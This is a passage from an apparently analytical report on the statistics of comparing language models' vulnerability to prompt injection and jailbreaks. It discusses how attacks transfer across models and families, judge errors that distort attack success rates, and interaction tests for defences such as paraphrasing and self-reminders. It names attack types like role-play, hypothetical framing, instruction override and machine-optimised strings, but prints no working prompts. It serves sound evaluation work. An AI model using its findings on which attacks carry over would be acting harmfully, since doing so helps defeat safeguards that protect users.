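Korgul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that each model has weaknesses of its own. They report that GPT-5 gave way most often to messages appealing to social proof or consistency, and DeepSeek-R1 to messages appealing to authority. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the messages combined seven principles of persuasion with five methods of manipulation, and GPT-5's 80 failures average just over two for each of the 35 combinations. A couple of different outcomes could change which combination came first.

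To test the effect of wording, they changed up to 20% of the hidden text in two tasks so that it mentioned what the user had asked for. On the calendar task, this raised the success rate in all six models, from an average of 3.3% to 18.6%. On the food-delivery task, the rate rose from 0% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not change for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 3.7, and fell slightly for DeepSeek-R1. The models therefore seem to share a sensitivity to this kind of rewording on the calendar task but differ on the food-delivery task. But each rate comes from only 35 runs, and the contrast between Gemini and DeepSeek is the most striking of many possible comparisons.

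### Models from the same developer

Gray Swan held an even larger competition earlier, in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and that more than 62,000 succeeded. When the organisers tried the successful attacks on other models, they too found that attacks that had worked on resistant models carried over best and that the weaker models were vulnerable to attacks designed for others. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks carried over.

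The organisers also found that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to fail on the same attacks. One attack template worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of scenarios on three Gemini models, compared with 33% on two models from other developers, Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

This could mean that a developer's models share particular weaknesses, perhaps because the developer reuses training data or methods. But models from one developer often have similar levels of resistance too, and under the nested pattern any two equally resistant models will fail on the same attacks, whoever made them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how well an attack on one model carries over to another model from the same developer and to an equally resistant model from a different developer.

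The 2026 rerun allows a rough version of this comparison. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Claude Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time. Among attacks taken from other models, only those that had broken its sibling Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked more than 10% of the time. That looks like a weakness shared within the Claude family, but attacks that had broken Claude Haiku 4.5 did not exceed 10%. Sonnet had been harder to break than Haiku in the competition, so the Sonnet attacks may have worked on Opus partly because they were stronger. I would not rule out either explanation on these figures.

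Models from different developers clearly differ in overall vulnerability, and this holds for newer models too. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a prompt-injection benchmark that gives the attacker 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded between 2.0% and 5.9% of the time against four Claude models and between 20.0% and 43.9% of the time against four GPT models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the model as the company's most robust yet on a similar external benchmark.

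The failure rates of other models in the same family give a good first estimate of how often a model will fail, but rates can differ widely within a family. GPT-5.6 Luna failed more than twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the 2026 rerun, Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Weaknesses that stay with one model or family

Some attacks do seem to be specific to certain models. The organisers of the 2026 competition published 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. Differences in how easy the models are to break don't easily explain this on their own, because the closed models included Nova 1 Premier and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were nearly as easy to break as Qwen3 VL. An attack strong enough to break Qwen should usually have broken one of them too.

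But the organisers selected these attacks because they had failed elsewhere, and selecting this way also picks up attacks that succeeded once by luck. According to *CT0* (2026), a technical report on a cybersecurity model, only seven of 89 worked on a much smaller Qwen model, by a looser measure based only on whether the agent's first action matched the attacker's request. The attacks may exploit something peculiar to the original model, or many of them may rarely work on any model. Running each one several times on the original model would help distinguish these possibilities.

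The clearest evidence that some weaknesses are specific to certain models comes from machine-optimised attack strings. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that these strings carry over within a model family but rarely beyond it. Differences in overall vulnerability can't fully explain this, because the strings seldom worked even on Gemini 2.5 Flash, against which 30% of the attacks in TRAP had succeeded.

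A model can also be unusually weak in one setting. In the 2026 competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when the agent was operating a computer and 8.9% of the time when it was using software tools. Across all models, the rates were 3.1% for operating a computer and 4.8% for using tools. A difference in overall vulnerability can't produce this reversal, although participants' choices of attack might have. Without the computer scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have had the highest success rate, but by a much smaller margin.

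### What to expect of a new finding

When an attack written in ordinary language breaks one model, the best starting assumption is that other models share the weakness. If that model is one of the most resistant, the attack will probably work on many weaker ones too. An attack that breaks only a weak model most likely works because that model is weak in general.

By contrast, a machine-optimised string probably exploits something particular to one model or its close relatives, so its failure on other developers' models is unsurprising and is little evidence of how safe they are in general. Unusual weakness in one setting, like Gemini 2.5 Pro's in operating a computer, could be a real difference, since developers may well have trained their models for that setting to different degrees. But a single surprising rate could also reflect which attacks people happened to try.

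These assumptions come almost entirely from prompt injection. Models might share factual mistakes, or sensitivity to how a user phrases a harmless question, to a different degree. An evaluator studying those failures would have to measure the overlap separately, by giving several models the same questions and checking whether they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

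## Checking that the models were measured alike

A gap between two models' failure rates can be far too large to be due to chance and still come entirely from how the evaluator measured them. A significance test can't catch this, because it only shows whether the gap would probably reappear if someone repeated the same measurement with the same flaws.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, such as the chance that a model gives real help with a harmful request, for a certain population of requests and an attacker with a certain number of tries. They argue that two rates are comparable if the underlying quantities are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. They found that published attack success rates often measure different quantities, so comparing them is like comparing survival after two years on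 one drug with survival after three years on another.

### One try or 392

Their main example is Huang and colleagues' 2023 comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation repeats the same request under many sampling settings, which control how random the model's answers are, and succeeded on 89% of requests. GCG adds a machine-optimised string to the request and succeeded on 31%.

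Huang and colleagues generated one response per request for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, they generated 392 responses per request (eight under each of 49 settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. If each response independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that all 392 would fail would be 0.99³⁹², or about 2%, so at least one would succeed for about 98% of requests. The rates of 89% and 31% therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show which attack is better.

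Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. Under almost all settings, about 20% of single responses from the 13B model succeeded. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the responses became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it also left fewer with practically no chance.

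Evaluators can be misled even when they give two models the same number of tries. For example, model A might always comply with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while model B complies with each of the 100 requests 20% of the time. With one try per request, both models comply with 20% of the requests on average. After 50 tries per request, model A has complied with only 20% of the requests, but model B has complied at least once with practically all of them. Evaluators who report that model B is weaker therefore have to state how many tries they mean.

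### A judge that errs differently on two models

The second main problem is the judge. Its true-positive rate is the share of real failures that it marks as failures, and its false-positive rate is the share of other responses that it wrongly marks as failures. The rate that an evaluator can expect to measure is:

measured rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

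Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's responses. But the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The error rates in the table follow from these numbers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
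| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured failure rate | 46% | 60% |

With 1,000 responses from each model, a gap of 14 percentage points would have a p value below one in a billion, even though the models are equally vulnerable. Collecting more responses would only make the p value smaller. Reporting the judge's accuracy for each model wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the judge is equally accurate on both.

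Judges do treat real models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judges against human labels. On plain harmful requests, one judge agreed with the human labels on 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. These accuracies are low partly because the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. They selected both models' responses in the same way, so the selection doesn't explain why the judge did worse on Llama.

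In the table above, the judge creates a false level difference. If its errors also depend on the kind of attack, it can create a false interaction, which looks like a model-specific vulnerability. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each. For one attack, which rewrites the request, two of their judges gave these success rates:

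| Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule (no refusal phrase in the response) | 66% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B with detailed scoring instructions | 0% | 64% | 4% |

Vicuna and Qwen3 are equally weak to rewriting under the keyword rule, but under the second judge Vicuna has a large weakness that the others lack. The second judge is probably more accurate, since a response can avoid every refusal phrase and still not help. But nobody checked this judge against human labels in this experiment, and it belongs to the same family as one of the models it judged.

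The models' overall order was more stable. Vicuna had the highest average rate across the eight attacks, Qwen3 the second highest and Llama 2 the lowest under all three of the study's judges. A large difference in average rates may therefore hold under a different judge even when a claim about one attack does not.

Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues note that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will flag at least one of 50 such responses about 39.5% of the time. They also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, without any attack. The keyword rule counted a success on every request and the Qwen3 judge on half of them, while one author's informal reading found successes on about 42%. With one try per request, neither judge had counted any. Repetition therefore exposed real failures, but the keyword rule counted more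 than twice as many as the author did.

### Why agreement between judges is not enough

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight AI judges the same 900 responses from each of two models. Depending on the judge, the share marked as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 19.9% for Gemma-3-12B. The judge that marked none of Gemma's responses as compliant still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78% of them, because most were plain refusals.

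All eight judges rated Qwen as more compliant than Gemma, by between 0.8 and 6.6 percentage points. Human annotators found the reverse in a sample they labelled, with compliance rates of 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma, but the sample was too small to show which model complies more. If the judges make similar mistakes, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of harmful request on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

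Labelling some responses by hand lets an evaluator estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For model B in the earlier example, this gives (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 50%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust the failure rate that a model must stay below, and estimates the error rates from a small labelled set.

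But a small labeled set leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator labels 50 real failures and 50 other responses from each model. The corrected difference between models A and B would still have a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points, no matter how many more responses the judge scored.

### Two Llama versions and a curly apostrophe

A small study shows how a judge's mistake can produce a convincing difference between two models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven models with downloadable weights, from five developers. They used 50 prompts for each of five kinds of attack: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, instruction override and obfuscation, which disguises the text of the request. Each model answered all 250 prompts once, in the same order and with the same settings.

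Niloy and Rahaman scored every response with two judges. The rule-based judge counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or had fewer than 50 characters, and as a successful attack otherwise. The content judge, the model Phi-4-14B, labelled each response as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused, and the first two labels counted as successful attacks. They did not validate either judge against human labels.

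The rule-based judge gave Llama-3-8B a success rate of 16.8% and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, 40.8%. With 250 responses from each model, chance can't plausibly explain such a gap. An evaluator might have concluded that Meta had weakened the model's safety training between versions.

However, the judge's list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. At least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 102 supposed successes were refusals of this kind. Niloy and Rahaman counted another 31 for Llama-3.2-3B and reported none for Llama-3-8B.

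| Scoring method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based judge | 16.8% | 40.8% |
| Rule-based judge, without the 49 known errors | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| Content judge, harmful or partly harmful | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| Content judge, harmful only | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Removing the 49 errors shrinks the gap from 24 percentage points to about four, which could easily be due to chance. Under the content judge, the gap is about one point (p = 0.73). Niloy and Rahaman therefore call the original gap an artefact and draw no conclusion from it about Meta's training.

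The content judge has defects too, so it doesn't prove that the two versions are equally safe. It saw only the first 500 characters of each response, because the researchers had not stored the rest. They had already seen its results when they decided to count partly harmful responses as successes, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The judge, Phi-4, is also one of the seven models tested. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself, since it gave itself a rate of 20.0%, compared with 11.2% from the rule-based judge. The apostrophe count is better evidence against the gap, because anyone with the responses can check it by reading them.

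The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest success rate of the seven under the rule-based judge and the second lowest under the content judge. Mistral-7B's high rate depends less on the judge. It ranked first under the content judge, with 62.0%, and also when only fully harmful responses counted, with 8.8%. With the known apostrophe errors corrected, it would also rank first under the rule-based judge, with 39.6%. The study's results on defences come from the rule-based judge alone, so they are less reliable.

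### What to check first

Evaluators who have saved their responses can find many of these faults without running new experiments. Before testing whether a difference is due to chance, they should ask:

- Did every model get the same prompts?
- Did every model get the same number of tries?
- Did the models run with the same settings, such as randomness, reasoning level and length limit?
- Did the attackers put equal effort into each model?
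- Did the same judge score all the responses by the same definition of failure, and how often was it wrong about each model?

Even identical prompts can give a misleading comparison of models' safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activity from a published benchmark and found only one that a model would clearly break the developer's policy by answering. A model that answers the other nine may be more helpful rather than less safe. The comparison is also unfair if one developer has already trained its model on the prompts.

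Trying the same number of attacks on each model isn't enough to make a comparison fair. If a team develops an attack on model A and then tries it unchanged on model B, model A will tend to look especially weak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the report behind FAR.AI's security ranking, avoided this by running the same 1,500 attacks on all four models, without tuning them to any one model. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as biology or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 designed by an experienced tester, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Grok's count was 3.5 times Gemini's with the random attacks but only 1.7 times with the expert ones, so the size of a gap can depend on the attackers' skill even when they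 treat both models alike.

In the first screening round, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level and the other two models at a high one. Timm and colleagues say this doesn't affect the comparison, because they found no universal attacks on the two models with the lower setting. This doesn't fully answer the concern, since an attack that works on those two models only at the high level would have dropped out in the first round. But the difference in settings would have to have a very large effect to explain a gap between zero and 385.

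Timm and colleagues also reported the judge's errors for each model, which few evaluators do, based on 600 responses that people had labelled. The judge missed similar shares of real successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the 200 labelled responses included at most a handful of real successes, too few to show how often the judge misses them. A judge's misses will usually be hardest to measure on the models that look safest, because resistant models produce few real successes to check.

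The judge also missed a third of real successes in biology, compared with 11% in cyberattacks. If it missed a third of the successes of every biology attack, even one that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% cut-off. This could partly explain why Grok 4.5 had no universal attacks in biology but many in other areas. It can't be the whole reason, because ten of the expert-designed attacks passed the cut-off on the older Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5's provider also blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before they reached the model. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would need to label a sample of Grok 4.5's biology responses by hand and measure the judge's error rates on them.

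## Testing the difference between models

Two models' results will differ somewhat by chance even when every prompt, setting and judge is the same. Many evaluators test each model separately and, like the investigators in the dislocated-shoulder trial, treat a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other as a real difference, even though neither test compares the two models.

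### Why two separate tests are not enough

Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, pointed out that a large change in significance can correspond to a small change in the underlying quantity, one that chance could easily produce. In an example from an earlier blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 10. The first effect is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not (p = 0.32). But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of 14, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero (p = 0.29).

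Even a much larger gap between p values can mean little. Almost everyone would dismiss a p value of 0.2, and most people would call 0.005 strong evidence. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) notes that these p values correspond to results 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. If someone ran the same experiment twice, the two results would be at least that far apart about 28% of the time.

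Suppose a fix helps two models equally, and a separate test on each model has a 50% chance of detecting the benefit. Half the time, exactly one of the two tests will be significant, and the fix will seem to work on only one model. Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, simulated trials in which a treatment had the same effect in both subgroups. Separate tests wrongly suggested a subgroup difference in 7% to 66% of the trials, depending on the treatment's overall effect, usually because the effect was significant in only one subgroup. A test of the difference itself was wrong in 5% of trials, the error rate researchers accept when they call p < 0.05 significant.

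Trained researchers make this mistake too. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles in five leading journals and found 78 that compared two effects correctly and 79 that relied on separate tests.

### The interaction test

The correct test divides the difference between the two effects by the standard error of that difference. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, explain how to calculate it. The square of a standard error is a variance, and when two estimates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances:

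z = (effect 1 − effect 2) ÷ √(standard error 1² + standard error 2²)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p value below 0.05.

Altman and Bland apply this to a pooled analysis of hormone replacement therapy. On average, the therapy cut fracture risk by 33% in women under 60 (p = 0.03) and by 12% in older women (p = 0.22). The interaction test gives a z of −1.24 and a p value of 0.2, so there is no good evidence that the effect differs by age, although comparing the two p values would suggest that the therapy protects only younger women.

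Readers can often test a claimed difference between models even when the evaluators did not. They need only the published estimates and confidence intervals, because dividing the width of a 95% interval by 3.92 gives the standard error. For ratios, such as relative risks, the calculation uses logarithms.

Altman and Bland also warn against assuming that two estimates don't differ significantly because their confidence intervals overlap. If two estimates each have a standard error of 1 and lie 3 apart, their 95% intervals overlap, but the difference is significant at the 5% level (z = 2.1).

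A fix's effect on each model is usually measured as a log odds ratio, which is the log-odds of failure with the fix minus the log-odds without it. Its standard error can be calculated from the counts. If f runs fail and s do not, the log-odds are ln(f/s), with a variance of about 1/f + 1/s. This follows because a failure rate p over n runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the variance of the log-odds is 1/(np(1 − p)), which equals 1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)).

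A log odds ratio involves two rates, so its variance is the sum of the reciprocals of four counts. The interaction involves four rates, so its variance is the sum of eight reciprocals. The smallest count matters most, since a count of 1 adds 1 to the variance and a count of 100 adds 0.01.

### Two defences on two models

Niloy and Rahaman tested four defences on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using ten obfuscation prompts and ten role-play prompts. In the paraphrase defence, the model rewrites the user's request to remove any adversarial framing, then answers the rewritten version. The self-reminder defence adds an instruction to refuse harmful requests however the user frames them. They concluded, mainly from the paraphrase results, that defence effectiveness is "strongly model-dependent". They report no interaction test, but their counts are enough to calculate one.

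| | Paraphrase | Self-reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, successful attacks out of 20 | 10 → 12 | 10 → 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, successful attacks out of 20 | 9 → 1 | 9 → 1 |
| Mistral-7B, log odds ratio (standard error) | 0.41 (0.64) | −2.20 (0.87) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, log odds ratio (standard error) | −2.74 (1.12) | −2.74 (1.12) |
| Difference (standard error) | 3.15 (1.29) | 0.55 (1.42) |
| z | 2.44 | 0.39 |
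| p value | 0.015 | 0.70 |
| 95% confidence interval for the difference | 0.62 to 5.68 | −2.23 to 3.33 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the log odds ratio is ln(1/19) − ln(9/11), or −2.74. Its variance is 1/1 + 1/19 + 1/9 + 1/11, or 1.25, so its standard error is 1.12.

The paraphrase defence therefore seems to affect the two models differently. The standard error formula is unreliable when a count is as low as 1, but an exact test, which doesn't use that formula, also gives a p value of about 0.015. The size of the interaction is very uncertain. The estimate of 3.15 means that the odds ratio on Mistral was 23 times that on Llama, but the confidence interval runs from about 2 to about 290 times.

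The finding is also fragile. With three successful attacks on the defended Llama instead of one, the p value would be 0.053. It would be about the same if three of the nine successful attacks on the undefended Llama were really refusals, which is quite possible because Niloy and Rahaman used the rule-based judge that missed curly apostrophes. The p value also isn't adjusted for the fact that the paraphrase result is the most striking of the results for four defences.

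Even if the interaction is real, its cause is uncertain. Each model paraphrased the requests itself, so the two didn't receive quite the same fix. Llama may have answered more safely after a paraphrase, or it may just have been better at removing the adversarial framing. An evaluator could find out which by having one model paraphrase the requests for both.

The self-reminder defence shows no detectable interaction, but its confidence interval includes 3.15, so it could depend on the model as much as the paraphrase defence appears to. The two interactions differ by 2.60, with a standard error of 1.69, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.12). Concluding that only one defence depends on the model because only one interaction is significant would repeat Gelman and Stern's error, with two interactions in place of two effects.

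These calculations treat all the responses as independent, although both models answered the same 20 prompts with and without each defence. Ignoring this pairing probably makes the standard errors too large. A prompt that works without a defence is more likely than others to work with one, so comparing results prompt by prompt cancels out part of the chance variation.

An evaluator would use the pairing by subtracting the change on Llama from the change on Mistral for each prompt, averaging the 20 differences and dividing the average by its standard error. For the paraphrase defence the average is 0.5, because Mistral gained two successes and Llama lost eight. But the standard error depends on which prompts changed, and Niloy and Rahaman published only the totals.

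### Percentage points or log-odds

The self-reminder cut the success rate by 40 percentage points on both models, so in percentage points there is no interaction at all. In log-odds there is a small one, because the odds of a successful attack fell by 89% on Mistral and by 94% on Llama. Here the disagreement hardly matters, since neither scale shows a detectable difference. It matters more when models start from very different rates:

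| | Failure rate before the fix | Failure rate after the fix | Change in points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 20% | −30 | divided by 4 |
| Model B | 10% | 2.7% | −7.3 | divided by 4 |

In percentage points, the fix seems about four times as effective on model A as on model B, but model B's rate started at only 10%, so it could not have fallen by 30 points (a floor effect). Similarly, a model that already fails 95% of the time can get at most five points worse, so it may look immune to anything an attacker adds (a ceiling effect). When two models start at different rates, that difference alone can therefore look like an interaction.

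The problem is general. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025) point out in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* that if two factors both affect an outcome and do not interact when effects are measured in percentage points, they must interact when effects are measured as relative risks, and vice versa.

Using log-odds doesn't always solve this problem. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) describes a trial of ultrasound scans for babies with suspected hip problems. Among babies under strong suspicion, the scans reduced the share treated from 97% to 68%. Among those under moderate suspicion, the share was 32% without scans and 28% with them. The interaction between scanning and level of suspicion was highly significant in odds ratios and in percentage points (p < 0.001 for both), but not significant in relative risks (p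 = 0.14).

Each test uses a different definition of "the same effect." If the scans had reduced treatment by the same proportion as in the strong group, 23% of babies in the moderate group would have received it. The same reduction in percentage points would have left about 4%, as would the same odds ratio. The actual figure was 28%, which is far from 4% but close enough to 23% that chance could explain the difference.

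White and Elbourne recommend choosing a scale before seeing the data, preferably the one on which the effect is most likely to be the same in every subgroup. For an AI model, this choice should depend on how the fix works. A filter that sits in front of the model and blocks 70% of attacks at random would cut a failure rate of 80% to 24% and a rate of 10% to 3%. Both rates fall by 70%, but the odds fall by 92% for the first model and 72% for the second, so a test in log-odds could find an interaction even though the filter worked the same way on both. Log-odds are a more natural choice for training that makes a model more resistant in general, because they fit a simple pattern in which an attack's success depends on its strength minus the model's resistance.

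A floor that comes from the measurement remains on any scale. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of refusals as failures, even a perfect fix will leave a measured failure rate of 5%.

Percentage points are still the right scale for deciding how much a fix is worth. In the invented example, the fix prevents 30 failures per 100 attempts on model A and about seven on model B, regardless of how the odds change. Kowall and colleagues note that guidelines for reporting trials recommend giving both absolute and relative effects.

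### When a fix helps one model and harms another

If a fix lowers one model's failure rate and raises another's, the effects go in opposite directions on every scale, including percentage points, relative risk and log-odds. Gail and Simon (1985) called this a qualitative or crossover interaction, and distinguished it from an interaction in which the effect varies only in size. They considered reversals more important for treatment, because a doctor may need to give different patients different drugs. Likewise, an AI developer who finds a real reversal has a good reason not to apply the same fix to every model.

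But a reversal needs its own evidence, and the paraphrase results provide little. Successful attacks fell on Llama and rose on Mistral, but the rise was only from 10 to 12 (p = 0.53). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio on Mistral runs from 0.43 to 5.3, so paraphrasing could have more than halved the odds of a successful attack or multiplied them by five. The significant interaction comes mainly from the large fall on Llama, and its p value would still have been 0.033 if Mistral's count had stayed at 10.

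Gail and Simon's test checks for a reversal like this one. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program, describes a version based on differences in rates. This version divides each group's effect by its standard error, squares the result and sums the squares separately for positive and negative effects. The test uses the smaller sum, so a reversal is significant only if the evidence is strong in both directions. For the paraphrase defence, the p value is about 0.26. Niloy and Rahaman also warned that the increase on Mistral was too small to support a strong claim.

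A non-significant result from this kind of test isn't very reassuring either. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the two most common tests for reversals, including Gail and Simon's, as biased and not very powerful. An evaluator who is worried that a fix harms one model should run more prompts on that model, with and without the fix.

### An additive baseline for many models and attacks

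Evaluators usually compare more than two models and two conditions, so they may have a large table of failure rates and want to know which entries are unusual. An entry can look like a model-specific vulnerability if it is higher than both the model's rates on other attacks and other models' rates on the same attack.

In the invented example at the start of this report, this rule would wrongly flag translated requests for the version of model B that is merely worse overall, because its 80% there is higher than both its own rate on role-play and model A's rate on translation. Adding 40 points for the weaker model and 20 for translation to model A's 20% on role-play also gives 80%. This sum is an additive baseline, and an interaction is a departure from it, so this example has none.

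*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a rule of this kind goes wrong. The study tested whether language models treat people with two particular identities differently from what each identity alone would predict. Models answered 82 questionnaire items about 10,000 invented people in India, and the researchers examined 738 pairs of identities. Many published audits report a pair if the answers about it are further from a reference point than the answers about either identity alone.

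Their example is a model that rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. If the effects simply add up, the model rates a Muslim woman three points higher on anxiety and four points higher on depression. Her distance from the reference person is √(3² + 4²), or five points, more than for either identity alone. The usual rule would count this as an interaction, although there is none.

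Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from the real answers of three models, keeping the effect of each identity but removing every interaction. The usual rule, combined with a standard significance test, flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs per dataset and at least one pair in every dataset. All of these were false positives. A method based on an additive baseline flagged an average of 0.09 pairs per dataset.

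A suitable test, rather than the additive baseline, removed the false findings. The standard test shuffled the identities among the invented people, so it checked whether identity had any effect at all. Since single identities did affect the answers, many pairs passed without any interaction. When the researchers tested the usual rule against data that preserved the effects of single identities, it flagged only 0.03 pairs per dataset. However, it then found only 32% of the deliberately planted interactions, compared with 84% for the additive baseline.

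The two approaches also gave different results on the models' real answers. Across 13 open models, the usual rule flagged an average of 52 pairs per model and the additive baseline flagged 22, but only about nine pairs were on both lists.

For model-specific vulnerabilities, the model replaces one identity and the kind of attack replaces the other. The additive baseline combines the model's general weakness with the attack's general strength. Testing whether a failure rate is above average, or whether models differ at all, has the same flaw as Rahul's shuffling test. The right comparison is with the results expected if models differed in weakness and attacks differed in strength, but the two didn't interact.

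In Niloy and Rahaman's results, for example, the highest of the 35 failure rates under the content judge was Mistral-7B's 94% on hypothetical framing, which looks like an obvious model-specific vulnerability. The table compares Mistral with the other six models on all five kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Mistral-7B | Average of the other six models | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
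| Direct request | 46% | 1% | 45 | 4.1 |
| Role-play | 62% | 6% | 56 | 3.2 |
| Hypothetical framing | 94% | 47% | 47 | 2.9 |
| Instruction override | 36% | 3% | 33 | 2.8 |
| Obfuscation | 72% | 61% | 11 | 0.5 |

Mistral is much weaker than the other models on four of the five kinds of attack, and its gap on hypothetical framing is about the usual size for Mistral. Its 94% failure rate there therefore mostly reflects a weak model and a strong attack. Its unusual result is on obfuscation, where it is only slightly worse than the others. An evaluator who looked only for high failure rates would miss this, because Mistral's 72% failure rate on obfuscation is also high.

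Doing this for every entry in a table requires a statistical model, usually a logistic regression in which the log-odds of failure are the sum of one number for the AI model and one for the kind of attack. Adding percentage points instead can predict a negative failure rate, such as −4% for Llama-3-8B on direct requests. After fitting the regression, the evaluator tests how far each result departs from the fitted value.

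Even with a good baseline, a test can flag an interaction that comes only from how answers are recorded. In Rahul's datasets, rounding answers to a four- or five-point scale created small departures from the baseline in about three of the 738 pairs. With rounding, the additive method flagged at least one pair in 20% of datasets, up from 8.7%. A judge that scores a partly harmful response as a simple success or failure rounds even more coarsely, so small interactions in failure rates deserve little trust.

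### Why interactions need large samples

An interaction is harder to detect than an overall effect of the same size. Suppose an evaluator estimates the effect of a fix on each of two models, and each estimate has variance V. The average of the two estimates has variance V/2, while their difference has variance 2V, so the difference has twice the standard error. To detect an interaction as large as the average effect with the same power, the evaluator needs four times as many runs.

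The simulations by Brookes and colleagues are consistent with this. Detecting an interaction twice as large as the overall effect required no extra patients, and detecting one of equal size required four times as many. Interactions smaller than a fifth of the overall effect, which are more plausible in practice, required at least 100 times as many.

Suppose a fix cuts the failure rate from 50% to 40% on one model and from 50% to 20% on another. The average reduction is 20 points, and so is the difference between the two reductions. An evaluator needs about 44 runs of each model with the fix and 44 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the average reduction. The same chance of detecting the difference requires about 177 runs of each model with the fix and 177 without it. If the reductions were 18 and 22 points instead, each of those numbers would rise to about 4,500.

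With 20 runs in each condition, as in Niloy and Rahaman's experiment, the chance of detecting that 20-point difference would be about 16%. The result would be significant only if the observed difference were at least 42 points, about twice the real one. The 50-point difference in the paraphrase results is probably exaggerated in the same way, even if the interaction is real.

Evaluators can often afford thousands of runs, but it is much harder to find thousands of prompts that are really different from one another.

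### Near-duplicate prompts

The formulas above assume that results on different prompts are independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 harmful requests and words each one in five ways, making 100 prompts. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the other four. The 100 prompts therefore provide less information than 100 unrelated ones, though usually more than 20.

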